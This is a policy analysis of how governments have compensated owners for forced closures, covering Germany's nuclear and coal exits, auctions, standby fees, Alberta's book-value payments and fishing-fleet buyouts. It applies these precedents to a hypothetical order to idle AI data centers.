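Germany decided in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Parliament gave each reactor an allowance of electricity it could still produce, based on a working life of 32 years, and the reactor had to close once it had used this up. Companies could transfer allowances from older reactors to newer ones. In autumn 2010 a new government increased the allowances by enough for about twelve more years per reactor. After Fukushima, parliament cancelled the increase and set closing dates for all reactors, the last at the end of 2022.

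E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) upheld most of it. The German constitution requires compensation for every expropriation, but the judges held that the state expropriates property only if it takes it from the owner and acquires it for itself or somebody else. A restriction on use is not an expropriation, even if it destroys almost all of the property's value. The judges reasoned that a state often removes things because they are harmful, and so does not want to own them. One of their examples was a ban on importing certain breeds of dog.

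An idling order would not be an expropriation under this definition, just as the wartime order that closed America's gold mines was not a taking. But German judges also require a restriction on property to be proportionate, and some restrictions are proportionate only if the state compensates the owner. The court called such payments exceptional and expected parliament to consider exemptions and transition periods first.

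The companies lost on the largest item, the 2010 addition of more than 1.8 million gigawatt-hours (GWh), which was almost twice what they had left from 2002. The court let parliament cancel it without compensation. The addition was a political decision in the companies' favour. They had done nothing to earn it and had held it for only a few months.

They also argued that reversing the policy was irrational because Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German reactors. The court disagreed, holding that parliament may respond to a change in what the public will accept when a technology carries a risk of very unlikely but very large accidents. A government that idled AI data centers after an accident abroad would surely cite this passage. But the court also warned that a change in public mood will often not justify a sudden change of policy that destroys investments people were entitled to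 rely on.

The court found that the state did have to provide for two losses. The first was the electricity from the 2002 volumes that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer produce before their reactors had to close. The court put this at about 46,000 GWh for Vattenfall and between 36,000 and 42,000 GWh for RWE, each roughly four years of output from one reactor. The volumes had strong protection because Parliament had granted them in 2002 as a form of compensation for ending the owners' unlimited right to run their reactors. Parliament had meant them to cover the owners' investment and a reasonable profit. RWE's unusable volume came mainly from Mülheim-Kärlich, a closed reactor that had received its volume because RWE dropped a damages claim against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate.

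The closing dates also treated competitors unequally. E.ON and EnBW could use all of their volumes and had spare capacity for at least 35,000 and 9,000 GWh more, respectively. RWE and Vattenfall could have offered their surplus to E.ON and EnBW, but these were the only two possible buyers and could largely have dictated the price.

The second loss was wasted investment, which is money a company spends in justified reliance on a government policy and loses when the government reverses that policy. E.ON and RWE said they had invested in older reactors because of the 2010 extension. The court protected only investments made between 28 October 2010, when parliament voted for the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the ministry issued its notice on the three-month shutdown. The governing parties had promised the extension a year earlier, but the judges wrote that until parliament votes, "investors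 act at their own risk".

These dates are strict for owners. Only a vote in parliament could create justified reliance, but a ministry's notice was enough to end it, even though the Hesse shutdown order that followed from the notice was unlawful. A government considering a pause on AI could similarly set a cut-off date by announcing its intention before it had a law in place.

The court left parliament to decide how much to pay. Compensation for the unused electricity volumes had to be appropriate but could be less than their full value. Parliament could instead let some reactors run longer or arrange for the volumes to be sold on fair terms. The court also ruled out paying twice, so if the state paid for electricity that a reactor could no longer produce, it did not also have to pay for the investments made to produce it. An owner of idle chips who claimed both lost profit and the chips'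 lost useful life would face the same objection.

### The failed repair of 2018

The court gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to correct the law. Parliament passed an amendment that required the companies to try to sell their surplus volumes and entitled them to compensation for whatever remained at the end of 2022. The companies would have learned the exact sum only in 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*, which put the expected cost at up to €1 billion. Vattenfall went back to the constitutional court.

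The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020) held that the amendment had never come into force. The European Commission generally has to approve state aid, meaning public money that favours particular firms, so Parliament had provided that the amendment would take effect only once the Commission approved it or issued a binding declaration that it needed no approval. The Commission's competition department sent only an informal letter, but the environment ministry mistook it for a binding declaration and announced that the law was in force. Three companies applied for compensation under it.

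The amendment would have failed anyway. To receive compensation, a company had to show that it had seriously tried to sell its surplus on "appropriate" terms, but nobody had defined those terms. A company that received a low offer had to either accept it and bear the loss or refuse it and risk getting nothing. The court considered this unreasonable, according to the summary in the federal government's 2021 bill for a new law, *Entwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes*. The court did not object to denying compensation to a company that had turned down a reasonable sale.

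An idling scheme would need a similar rule, because a data center owner can reduce its loss by renting out floor space or reselling electricity it has already contracted to buy. The state could fairly deduct what the owner could have earned this way. But before an owner has to decide on an offer, officials would have to publish the minimum price it must accept.

### How Germany calculated the €2.428 billion

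In March 2021 the government and the four companies agreed on fixed sums, which parliament then wrote into law. The government published the contract as the Bundesregierung's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021). It divides the money as follows, in millions of euros:

| Company | Unused volumes | Wasted investment | Total |
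|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425.4 | 0 | 1,425.4 |
| RWE | 860.4 | 20.0 | 880.4 |
| EnBW | 0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| E.ON | 0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Total | 2,285.8 | 142.5 | 2,428.3 |

The price for unused volumes was €33.22 per megawatt-hour (MWh). RWE had 25.9 million MWh left over, which came to €860.4 million at that price. The €20 million for wasted investment brings RWE's total to €880.4 million.

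Vattenfall's sum takes one more step. E.ON had room in its reactors for 13,000 GWh of Vattenfall's surplus but refused to pay more than €13.92 per MWh. The government added €19.30, which brought the price to €33.22. Vattenfall therefore received €181 million from E.ON on top of its €1.425 billion from the state. In return for its share, the state avoided paying the full price for electricity that somebody could still produce. (The contract also unwound some earlier sales of volumes to E.ON, so €181 million was not the only money that passed between the two companies.)

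The price of €33.22 was an estimate of lost profit. The environment ministry explained the government's calculation in a report to a parliamentary committee (BMU 2021). Officials started from market prices for electricity, assuming that a typical producer sells some of its output in advance and some on the day. They subtracted costs, using data from a real nuclear plant, and added back non-cash expenses such as depreciation. They then converted the yearly surpluses into a single present value of €23.25 per MWh after tax, or €33.22 before tax at a rate of 30%. An auditing firm checked the method and found the result reasonable.

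No court had prescribed this method, and BMU acknowledged that the government and the companies had disagreed about the calculation. The result also depended heavily on when it was calculated. German wholesale electricity cost about €50 per MWh in early 2021 and averaged about €235 in 2022, after Russia cut gas supplies to Europe. If the parties had negotiated two years later, the companies could have demanded several times as much.

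Waiting did make the quantity easier to measure. In 2016 the court had expected RWE to be left with 36,000 to 42,000 GWh. By 2021, with less than two years of operation to go, the figure was 25,900 GWh. At the price agreed later, a payment based on the 2016 forecasts would have overpaid RWE by €330 million to €540 million. The forecast for Vattenfall was nearly right.

EnBW thought it might need up to 2,000 GWh of Vattenfall's surplus, but the exact amount was still uncertain. Under the contract, the government first paid Vattenfall in full for this electricity, and EnBW agreed to pay the government €13.92 for each MWh of it that EnBW later produced.

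Wasted investment accounted for only about 6% of the settlement. The three companies had asked for around €280 million for it and received €142.5 million. *Die Schlussrechnung*, a commentary in the German economics journal Wirtschaftsdienst, notes that this was all the state paid for reversing its policy between 2010 and 2011. The commentary adds that the reversal also cost the state future income, because it had arranged to take half of the expected profits from the lifetime extension.

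### Vattenfall's arbitration and what the companies gave up

Vattenfall had brought its Energy Charter Treaty claim in 2012 at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes in Washington. The claim was for just under €4.7 billion, according to Greentech Media. Vattenfall accepted €1.425 billion from the state, about 30% of that amount. The German court's ruling that parliament could cancel the 2010 volumes without compensation would not have bound the arbitrators, which may explain part of the gap between the claim and the settlement.

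BMU told parliament that the arbitration had no influence on the amount of compensation. The ministry had an obvious reason to say so, but the price supports its claim. RWE, a German company with no treaty claim against its own country, received the same €33.22 per MWh as Vattenfall. The arbitration probably had more effect on the government's desire to settle than on the amount. By April 2021 Germany had spent €25.5 million on its defence, including €8.8 million on forensic accountants. The final negotiations took only three sessions, and the government's bill estimated that these would cost the four companies €38,592 in staff time.

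In return for the money, the companies agreed to end all their lawsuits over the 2011 exit, including the arbitration, and to bring no new ones. They accepted that the payments covered any interest owed since August 2011 and any tax due on the compensation. They could not sell volumes for which the state had paid. Under the contract's clawback clause, a company that broke its promise not to sue would have to return all its compensation with interest. The government's bill provided for a separate clawback in case the Commission or an EU court found that the payments were unlawful state aid.

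Neither side was entirely happy with the price, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*. Vattenfall's chief executive, Anna Borg, called it "a conservative implementation of the court decisions", while the German branch of Friends of the Earth thought it much too high. The law was due to take effect on 31 October 2021 and payment was due a month later, more than ten years after the reactors had stopped.

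### From reactor quotas to chips

Germany could calculate its payments fairly easily once the parties had agreed on a price, because a 2002 law had fixed each reactor's future output. No law guarantees a data center's owner a set number of computing hours. Officials would have to estimate how many chips would have been working, for how many hours and at what price, and the owner would dispute each number.

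The lack of a quota also weakens the owner's legal claim. The Federal Constitutional Court held that the constitution does not protect mere prospects of revenue and profit. RWE and Vattenfall won because parliament had promised them specific volumes in exchange for an earlier concession. The owner of an idled data center in Germany would have no such promise and would have to show on other grounds that the order was disproportionate.

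Unequal treatment might be the owners' best argument for compensation. Under a partial shutdown like the one Buterin proposed, the owners who stayed open could charge much higher prices while their competitors earned nothing. A company that lost all its data centers could compare itself to Vattenfall and argue that the state had unfairly spared its rivals. A government could reduce this problem by idling a similar share of each company's machines, or by making the companies that stayed open contribute to the compensation.

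Offline licensing, a proposal for controlling compute that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, would give each chip a fixed budget of operations, much like a quota. Officials could count what remained of the budget when they shut the chip down. But the German court did not regard an operating licence as property in its own right, and unlike the 2002 volumes, an ordinary licence would not compensate the owner for an earlier loss. The budget would therefore help officials measure the loss but might not entitle the owner to payment.

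Claims for wasted investment do not depend on a quota, so they would be easier to apply to AI. If a parliament voted in January for a ten-year programme to expand AI data centers and the government announced a pause in June, an owner could claim for money it had spent in between because of the programme. Spending prompted only by ministers' enthusiastic speeches or the general growth of the AI market would not qualify. The owner could also recover only the part of its spending that the pause had made worthless. A new chip that stands idle for two years may still have useful life afterwards, whereas improvements to a reactor that never restarts are a total loss. Most of the money that companies have put into AI data centers would probably not qualify under these limits.

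Germany's pricing method would also need to change. Officials used actual electricity prices from 2019 onwards, when the reactors had been closed for years. If a government used actual compute prices during a pause, it would pay owners for scarcity that the pause had created. It would be better to start with prices from just before the order and reduce them over time as the chips aged.

Officials would also have to treat costs differently. A reactor that closes for good eventually stops needing most of its operating staff and maintenance, so the government could subtract these costs from the lost revenue. An idled data center has to be ready to restart, so its standing costs continue. If officials subtracted those too, the owner would have to cover them itself.

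The ten-year wait for compensation would be the hardest part of Germany's nuclear exit to repeat. RWE and Vattenfall could wait because they were large utilities with other power plants, but a company that had borrowed heavily to buy its chips could not. Germany avoided such a wait when it began to close its coal plants by setting most of the payments before the plants shut down.

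## Setting the price beforehand: coal contracts, auctions and standby fees

Germany's July 2020 law to end coal power by 2038 set the terms of compensation before most of the plants closed. It promised €2.6 billion to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG, the main lignite company in eastern Germany, for their lignite plants. Owners of hard-coal plants had to bid for their payments in a reverse auction, where the lowest bids win. Germany was also still paying some older lignite plants to stay switched off but able to restart. The Canadian province of Alberta had used a simpler rule, paying coal-plant owners a share of their plants' book value.

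### RWE's contract

Lignite is a soft brown coal that contains too little energy to be worth moving far, so each large plant burns coal from a nearby mine. Closing a plant means replanning the mine too, which takes years. RWE and LEAG also owned about 90% of Germany's lignite capacity. EU rules normally require competitive bidding for this kind of payment, but according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024), Germany could negotiate because an auction with so few sellers was unlikely to be competitive. A government might also struggle to hold a competitive auction for AI compute if a handful of cloud companies own most of it.

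The negotiated sums covered lost profits, extra costs for the mines, social costs and the companies' promise not to sue, according to an official letter of 2021 published on the freedom-of-information site FragDenStaat. Lexxion's *The European Commission’s Opening Decision in the German Lignite Phase-Out Case*, an article based on a legal opinion for LEAG, argues that this promise was very valuable to the government, which had just agreed to pay €2.4 billion over its nuclear exit.

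RWE put its own loss at €8.7 billion (€5.5 billion in lost profits and €3.2 billion in additional costs) and settled for €2.6 billion, about 30% of that. Germany still had to convince the Commission that this was not too much, and its first attempt failed. Germany's original model had some plants running until they were 70 years old and included profits as late as 2061. It relied on energy forecasts from 2018 and gave separate figures for only two units. The Commission opened an in-depth investigation in March 2021.

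In December 2022 Germany submitted a much narrower calculation by a consultancy, r2b energy consulting. It covered only the nine units that had already closed or would close by March 2025, and it counted their lost profits only through the end of 2026. The consultants took electricity and carbon prices from futures, which are contracts for later delivery. They used futures prices from the two weeks before closure for units that had already closed, and from late October and early November 2022 for the rest.

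They then subtracted carbon allowances, the plants' fixed costs and the full cost of mining the lignite. The first model had left out the mines' fixed costs, which made the plants look more profitable than they were. They also reduced the electricity price by 1.7% in 2023, rising to 3.2% in 2026, because electricity would have been slightly cheaper if the closed plants had stayed open. Finally, they discounted the results to present value at 7.5% a year.

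The Commission favoured the futures prices because lignite companies usually sell their electricity up to three years ahead, so RWE could have locked in profits at those prices if it had been allowed to keep the plants. It ignored the profits claimed for 2026 because that year was more than three years away when the consultants collected their prices.

The lost profits came to €2.2 billion, or €2.0 billion without 2026. RWE's €2.6 billion was worth €1.7 billion in present value, because the government would pay it in ten yearly instalments without interest. The payment was therefore smaller than the loss, even though Germany had not counted the seven units that close last or any of the extra costs of the mines.

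This result depended heavily on luck. German electricity cost €30.5 per MWh on average in 2020, when parliament set the payment, and nearly eight times as much in 2022. In the model, RWE lost no profits by closing its Niederaußem D unit at the end of 2020, but it did lose profits by closing the neighbouring Niederaußem C a year later. Eight local energy companies complained to the Commission that Germany was using wartime prices to justify a promise it had made under completely different conditions. They were right that 2022 prices could not have been the reason for choosing €2.6 billion in 2020. But the Commission only had to decide whether the payment exceeded what RWE gave up, and at the prices RWE could have locked in, it did not.

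RWE's price was set early, but the contract barred any payment until the Commission approved it, which took until December 2023. By then the company had shut down five power plant units and a briquette factory, according to RWE's *European Commission approves compensation for early phase-out of coal* (2023), and had received nothing for them. It had also agreed to close its three newest units in 2030 instead of 2038 without extra compensation. Germany argued that higher revenue, partly from letting two older units run for another fifteen months, would make up for this.

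### LEAG's contract

The same calculation could not work for LEAG, whose plants close between 2028 and 2038, because no futures market reaches that far ahead. EU rules also require a government to update the compensation if a coal plant closes more than three years after the award, unless there are exceptional circumstances. LEAG argued that the end of a whole industry was exceptional. Germany and LEAG split the payment into a fixed part and a part that a regulator will calculate after the plants close. Clean Energy Wire's *EU clears €1.75 billion in compensation for early coal plant closures* reports that the Commission approved this arrangement in November 2025, up to the original limit of €1.75 billion.

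The fixed part covers costs that LEAG will bear whatever happens to electricity prices. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* lists payments to employees who lose income before they retire or find other work, extra costs after mining ends, and lost interest on the savings set aside for restoring the land. Table.Media's *EU Commission makes Leag compensation partly conditional* (2024) put this part at €1.2 billion, half for the mines and half for the staff. That left around €550 million for lost profits, a figure also given in a news report carried by World Energy.

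The formula for lost profits is in an annex to the amended contract, the Bundestag's *Änderungsvertrag zum öffentlich-rechtlichen Vertrag zur Reduzierung und Beendigung der Braunkohleverstromung in Deutschland* (2025). Without its many adjustments, it is:

Payment for one year = (electricity price + side income − fuel − carbon − avoidable fixed costs) × capacity × profitable hours

Everything inside the brackets is in euros per MWh. The electricity price is the average price at which futures for that year traded during the year before. Side income includes sales of heat and of gypsum, a by-product of cleaning the exhaust gas. The regulator counts only the hours in which the plant would have made money on the daily market, and lowers that number if the plant used to run less often than expected from prices alone.

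The payment depends heavily on the carbon price. Suppose an older 465-megawatt (MW) unit turns 36% of its fuel's energy into electricity and emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh of fuel. If electricity sells for €100 per MWh, carbon costs €50 a tonne and the unit would have run profitably for 5,000 hours, the margin is about €8 per MWh and the payment for the year is €19 million. This calculation uses the contract's figures for fuel and avoidable fixed costs, and ignores side income and inflation. With carbon at €70 a tonne, the margin is negative and LEAG receives nothing.

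The formula applies to each unit for up to five years after it closes, and never beyond 2042. It stops early if the result is zero or less for two years in a row. LEAG gets no compensation for lost profits on a unit it chooses to close ahead of schedule. Each year LEAG must send its figures to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which may check them with the help of outside experts.

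The contract's treatment of fixed costs would be useful for compute. For most units, it assumes that closing saves €11.28 per MWh in fixed mining costs at first, rising to €16.91 in the last three years of payment. A mine cannot shed all its staff and machinery in the month a plant closes, but it can shed more later. Many of an idle data center's standing costs also become avoidable over time, as leases expire and technicians leave. A formula that treated the first month's standing costs as permanent would overpay the owner in the second year.

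### Whether the plants would have closed anyway

Critics of both contracts argued that the state was paying for plants that had little future. They said rising carbon prices and cheap renewable power would have driven lignite out of the market, and pointed out that most of RWE's units dated from the 1960s and 1970s. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, told the Commission that coal plants around the world have retired at an average age of 46. On that basis, the law brought closure forward for only three of RWE's fifteen units and seven of LEAG's eleven.

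An analysis for Greenpeace objected to three assumptions in the formula behind the original €4.35 billion: the electricity and carbon prices were arbitrary, closure was assumed to save no fixed costs, and owners were compensated for four or five years when three would have been enough. Correcting any one of these would have roughly halved the total, and correcting all three would have reduced it to €343 million. *Assessment of the planned compensation payments*, by the German environmental research institute Öko-Institut, was less severe. It tested a deliberately generous rule and concluded that LEAG's lump sum was not justified under any foreseeable conditions, and that RWE's was justified only under certain assumptions about the cost of replanning its mines.

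RWE and LEAG replied that lignite was cheap to burn and would stay competitive, especially after Germany closed its nuclear plants and lost Russian gas. The Commission agreed for the years it examined. It noted that eight of the nine RWE units in the new calculation would still have been profitable, and that the calculation no longer depended on guesses about the 2030s or later.

Neither side could have settled this in 2020. The critics' forecast was reasonable at 2020 prices, but a war made it wrong for 2022. LEAG's formula handles the disagreement better than RWE's lump sum because it pays for lost profits only if the market of the 2030s would have produced them. However, that payment might turn out to be zero, so a bank would probably lend less against it.

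The same argument would arise over compute. Owners of the newest chips may have customers waiting, while owners of five-year-old chips may barely cover their electricity bills. A flat payment per chip would overpay the owners of the older chips, who might have switched them off soon anyway.

### Auctions for hard-coal plants

Hard-coal plants were easier to close by auction. They burn imported coal, so closing one does not disrupt a local mine, and they had many different owners. Each owner named the payment per megawatt it would accept to stop burning coal. If the bids exceeded the volume on offer, the Bundesnetzagentur divided each price by the plant's past CO2 emissions per megawatt and accepted the lowest results first. Winners received the price they had bid, up to a cap that fell over time.

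| Round | Results | Cap per MW | Offered | Accepted | Winning bids per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2020 | €165,000 | 4,000 MW | 4,788 MW | €6,047 to €150,000 |
| 2 | April 2021 | €155,000 | 1,500 MW | 1,514 MW | €0 to €59,000 |
| 3 | July 2021 | €155,000 | 2,481 MW | 2,133 MW | €0 to €155,000 |
| 4 to 6 | 2021 and 2022 | €116,000, €107,000 and €98,000 | about 2,400 MW | about 2,000 MW | At or below the cap |
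| 7 | August 2023 | €89,000 | 542 MW | about 280 MW | €45,000 to €85,200 |

The first auction cost the government much less than the price cap allowed. Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020) gives an average price of €66,259 per MW and a total of about €317 million. Paying every winner the cap would have cost €790 million.

Enerdata's *Germany awards 4.8 GW of contracts for early coal-fired plant closure* lists Vattenfall's Moorburg plant in Hamburg among the winners. Its two 800 MW units had opened only in 2015, at a cost of about €3 billion. Even at the highest winning price, Vattenfall would have received €240 million. A bid reflects what the owner still expects to earn from a plant, and Vattenfall evidently expected little. Compensation based on book value would probably have been far higher.

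Competition was even stronger in the following round, where no winner asked for more than €59,000, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of second coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). The regulator also ranked plants lower if the grid could not do without them. Paying such a plant to close would have wasted money, because the grid operators would have had to keep it in reserve.

In the summer of 2021 owners offered less capacity than the government wanted, so every bidder won, including those who had asked for the full €155,000. Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) gives an average price of €102,799, 55% more than in the first round. Other plants were closing or switching fuel on their own, so the regulator took the shortfall into account when setting the volume for the next round and did not force any owner to close a plant to cover it.

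By the last round, an owner who did not bid could be forced to stop burning coal without compensation. Six small plants won in August 2023, leaving the round 262 MW short of its target. Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023) announced that the regulator would fill the gap by banning coal at the oldest plant on its list, EnBW's HLB7, without compensation. The ban covered all of HLB7's nearly 780 MW, about three times the shortfall, because the regulator could not ban only part of a plant. HLB7 could have earned up to €69 million in the auction at the price cap. Staying out gained EnBW hardly any extra time to burn coal, since the ban would take effect 30 months after the regulator issued it and the winners also had to stop in March 2026.

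This threat of unpaid closure lowers bids because owners have less profit to give up. Suppose a plant earns a profit of €20,000 per MW each year and could run for fifteen more years. Ignoring interest, its owner would want €300,000 per MW to close voluntarily. If the law will close the plant without payment in four years, the owner loses only four years of profit by closing now and should accept €80,000 per MW. The falling caps also discourage owners from waiting for a better price, because the limit will be lower in the next auction.

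Over the seven rounds, 41 plants totalling about 10.7 gigawatts (GW) won payments, while the regulator ordered three plants totalling 1.4 GW to close without payment. From 2027, all further closures are ordered and unpaid. Germany could credibly threaten unpaid closures because it gave owners years of notice, which also makes such closures easier to defend under its constitution.

An auction would suit a government that wanted to idle a modest share of its compute. Owners could bid a monthly price per unit of computing power, and the least profitable machines would probably go first. An auction would work poorly for a cut of 90% or more, like the one Buterin proposed, because almost every bid would have to be accepted. Without competition, every sensible bidder would ask for the maximum price allowed, so the government would in effect set the price when it set that maximum. A threat of unpaid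 closure could push bids down again, but an order urgent enough to idle nearly all compute leaves no time for the years of warning that Germany gave.

### Standby fees

In 2016, Germany began paying the owners of lignite plants to keep them idle. It moved eight units, with a total capacity of about 2.7 GW, into a "security reserve" in stages. Each unit stayed there for four years and then closed permanently. The owners could not sell electricity from these units but had to be able to make them ready to run within ten days of a warning. A regular fee for keeping a plant off but restartable is called a standby payment. It resembles compensation for an order to idle computing capacity more closely than any of the payments for permanent closure do.

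The yearly fee followed a formula in the Energy Industry Act. Simplified, it is:

Fee = (revenue per MWh − fuel and carbon cost per MWh) × past yearly output − past fixed costs + fixed costs on standby

Revenue included both electricity sold in advance and the extra money an owner could make by running the plant at the most profitable hours, according to the German environmental economics institute FÖS (2020). The formula's last two terms adjust for the staff and maintenance that an idle plant no longer needs. The fee thus covers the owner's full lost profit. The economics ministry later modelled the compensation of RWE and LEAG on the same formula, according to a government answer quoted in a Bundestag parliamentary question.

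Germany expected the reserve to cost about €1.6 billion, or almost €150,000 per MW each year for 2.7 GW over four years. The average winner of the first hard-coal auction received less than half that amount per MW, as a single payment for giving up coal permanently. This comparison makes the reserve look somewhat more overpriced than it was, because lignite plants were cheaper to run and had more profit to lose, and their owners also had to keep crews ready. But the reserve's owners never had to compete for the fee, which surely raised it.

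The state did get some use out of the reserve in October 2022, when five of the units returned to the market after Russia had cut its gas deliveries. If Germany had closed them outright in 2016, it could not have brought them back so quickly. A government that idled AI chips would have to decide whether it wanted to be able to restart them quickly. If it did not care when or whether they restarted, it could pay a lower fee and let the owner do without most of the technicians.

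Germany's coal law replaced the security reserve with a similar arrangement for three lignite units, which will spend one to four years on standby before they close. One RWE unit will be on standby from the end of 2029 to the end of 2033, and its fee will depend on how profitable it was in the three years before standby. The Commission accepted that RWE could receive this fee on top of its €2.6 billion closure payment. The fee covers the years in reserve and the closure payment covers other units and other years, so RWE will not be paid twice for the same loss.

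A fee based on the past three years' earnings is easy to calculate because the accounts already exist, but it would work badly for AI. Three years is most of a chip's life, and many data centers have not been open that long. A company that had just installed its machines would have no earnings for those years, or no accounts at all, even though it could be about to start earning a lot.

### The Dutch limit on output

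The Netherlands tried something between full operation and standby. From January 2022, its coal plants could emit no more than 35% of the CO2 they would emit at full power, and the law promised their owners compensation. The limit was meant to last three years, but the government lifted it in June 2022 to save gas. It was separate from the ban on coal from 2030, which RWE and Uniper challenged in court.

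A power plant limited to 35% of its potential output loses less than 65% of its profit, because it can run when electricity is expensive and stay off when it is cheap. The owner of a data center under a similar limit would drop the customers who pay least. Officials who paid 65% of normal profit would therefore overpay, unless a shortage of compute had also made the lost hours more valuable.

The Dutch case also shows an advantage of monthly fees over a lump sum paid at the start. The limit was due to run for 36 months but ended after fewer than six. If the government had paid for the full period upfront, it would have had to try to recover most of the money, whereas monthly payments would have stopped when the limit ended.

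### Bitcoin miners in Texas

Owners of computers already accept money to switch them off, though for hours rather than years. Bitcoin miners compete to earn new coins by running specialised chips that use a great deal of electricity. In Texas, where power prices can jump to thousands of dollars per MWh during a heatwave, a miner can sometimes earn more by stopping than by mining.

Riot Platforms, one of the largest miners in the state, does this in two ways. It bought much of its electricity years ahead at a fixed price, and when the market price is high it shuts down and sells the electricity back. It also takes part in programmes in which the grid operator pays large users to be ready to cut demand on request. In August 2023 Riot received $31.7 million in credits, $24.2 million from selling power back and $7.4 million from the grid operator's programmes. The 333 bitcoins it mined that month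 were worth roughly $9 million.

Of these precedents, only Riot's involves idle computers. It shows that a company can switch off thousands of chips at short notice, restart them soon afterwards and agree on a price for this in advance. But the credits Riot received followed the price of electricity rather than the size of Riot's loss, and that August they came to more than three times the value of the coins it mined. Riot was also free to keep mining if the price did not suit it.

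Electricity prices would rarely be high enough to persuade owners of AI chips to shut them down. Suppose a chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts and the chip rents for $2 an hour. It earns about $1,400 for each megawatt-hour it uses, whereas a bitcoin miner in 2023 earned around $100. Texas power reaches $1,400 per megawatt-hour only in emergencies. A government that wanted AI chips off for a year would have to pay their owners for lost computing sales, not just for the electricity saved.

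The readiness programmes may be a better model than the resale of power. Under them, the grid operator pays for the right to call on a user later, before it knows whether it will need to. A government could similarly sign contracts with AI companies before a crisis. Each contract would set a small yearly fee, plus a larger monthly payment if the government orders the machines off. No government has yet done this for AI chips, and the yearly fees could add up to a large sum even if no order ever comes.

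### Book value in Alberta

Alberta decided in 2015 to end coal pollution from power plants by 2030. Under federal rules most of its coal plants would have closed by then anyway, but six newer units could have run longer. In November 2016 the province agreed to pay their owners, TransAlta, Capital Power and ATCO, a total of C$97 million a year for fourteen years, or about C$1.36 billion.

The province did not try to estimate future profits. In outline, the payment for each unit was:

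Payment = book value × (years of life lost after 2030 ÷ all remaining years of life)

If a unit had a book value of C$600 million and 30 years left to run, 15 of them after 2030, its owner would receive C$300 million. The owner could recover the rest by running the unit until 2030. Under this approach, the owner should get back the money spent on the unit but has no claim to the profits it might have made.

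Paying book value instead of lost profit favours owners of new plants with poor prospects over owners of old plants that still make money. By RWE's own accounting, it would have fully written off fourteen of its sixteen lignite units by the time they closed. The other two, the newest, would have had a combined book value of about €570 million in March 2030. If Germany had paid book value, RWE would have received at most about €570 million instead of €2.6 billion. Moorburg's owner, by contrast, would have received more under book value.

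For an idling order, the formula becomes simple. Suppose a company buys chips for $100 million and writes them off evenly over five years. A year later, they have a book value of $80 million and four years left. An order that idles them for two years takes up half of their remaining life, so the payment is $40 million, the same as the depreciation the company would record in those two years. An official could read this number from the company's accounts.

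However, the company can choose its depreciation schedule within the limits of accounting rules. If it writes chips off over six years instead of five, the yearly amount is lower but lasts longer. A company that expected an order could change its schedule in its favor, so the government would have to use the schedule that applied before it announced its plans. Book value also leaves out the costs of interest, rent and staff. Alberta's owners could pay these from the income of plants that were still running, but an idled data center has no such income.

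### When the order has to take effect within days

Negotiation is too slow for an emergency. RWE's first unit closed less than six months after parliament passed the law, but the company waited almost three more years for the Commission's approval. LEAG signed its original contract in February 2021, and approval took until November 2025. Auctions are faster, and the winners of the first hard-coal round, who learned the result on 1 December 2020, had to leave the electricity market by 1 January. But a government still needs time to write the rules and collect the bids, and it needs more bidders than it intends to pay.

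Book value is the easiest starting point for a government with only a few days to act, because large companies already have audited accounts. From the first month, the government could make a standby payment to each owner equal to the normal monthly depreciation on its idle machines, plus interest and other standing costs that the owner can document. This would not replace lost profit, and owners of very profitable chips would object. If the government wanted to cover some of that profit, it could add a payment calculated later from market data, as in LEAG's contract.

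Governments would still have to do most of the work before the emergency. The law would need to fix the formula, the accounts it uses and the date after which changes to them are ignored. Officials would also need a register of who owns the chips in each building, or they might pay a landlord for machines that belong to a tenant. In the EU, the Commission would have to approve the scheme in advance. Without that approval, a government could be unable to pay for years, even if it had set the price before the order.

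## What the money buys: lessons from fishing-fleet buyouts

Governments have paid owners to scrap fishing boats for more than thirty years, often without reducing how much fish the fleet could catch. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Have EU measures contributed to adapting the capacity of the fishing fleets* (2011), the fleets of the twelve countries that formed the European Union in 1992 shrank by 29% over the next sixteen years, but better technology left the smaller fleet able to catch about 14% more fish. A government that paid a fair price for idling AI chips could likewise fail to reduce computing capacity if owners decided which machines to offer and how to spend the money.

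### Paying boats to leave or to stay in port

Nobody owns a fish until someone catches it, so a boat owner who leaves fish in the sea to breed may lose them to another boat. Fleets therefore tend to grow larger than the stocks can support. Catch limits help, but owners with too little to catch press ministers to raise the limits. Paying some owners to leave eases that pressure and lets the rest earn a living.

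EU countries pay fishing-boat owners in two ways. Under permanent cessation, an owner scraps a boat and gives up its licence for a sum that usually depends on the boat's tonnage and sometimes its age. Under temporary cessation, the owner ties the boat up for a limited period and receives a daily or monthly payment. An idling order is closer to temporary cessation, because the owner keeps the machines and expects to use them again.

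Ireland recently used both. Its fleet lost quota under the post-Brexit trade agreement, and from October to December 2021 the government offered owners between €4,600 and €88,700 for each month in port, depending on boat size, according to the Irish parliamentary record (Oireachtas, 2022). The rates represented income minus variable costs such as fuel and provisions, according to the Irish government's *McConalogue announces one month extension to the Brexit Voluntary Tie-up Scheme*. The lost profit of an idle data center, R − A, is calculated the same way. Owners had to pass a third of the payment on to their crews (Irish government, *McConalogue announces Brexit Voluntary Tie-up Scheme for fishing vessels*).

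All boats in the same length class received the same rate, so officials did not have to examine each owner's accounts. But owners whose boats earned less than the average could make a profit by staying in port.

The tie-ups were meant to leave more quota for the boats that kept fishing, so they did not have to reduce Ireland's total catch. Something similar could happen with compute, against the government's wishes. If an idled data center's customers move to another one with spare capacity, total computing use falls by less than the capacity switched off.

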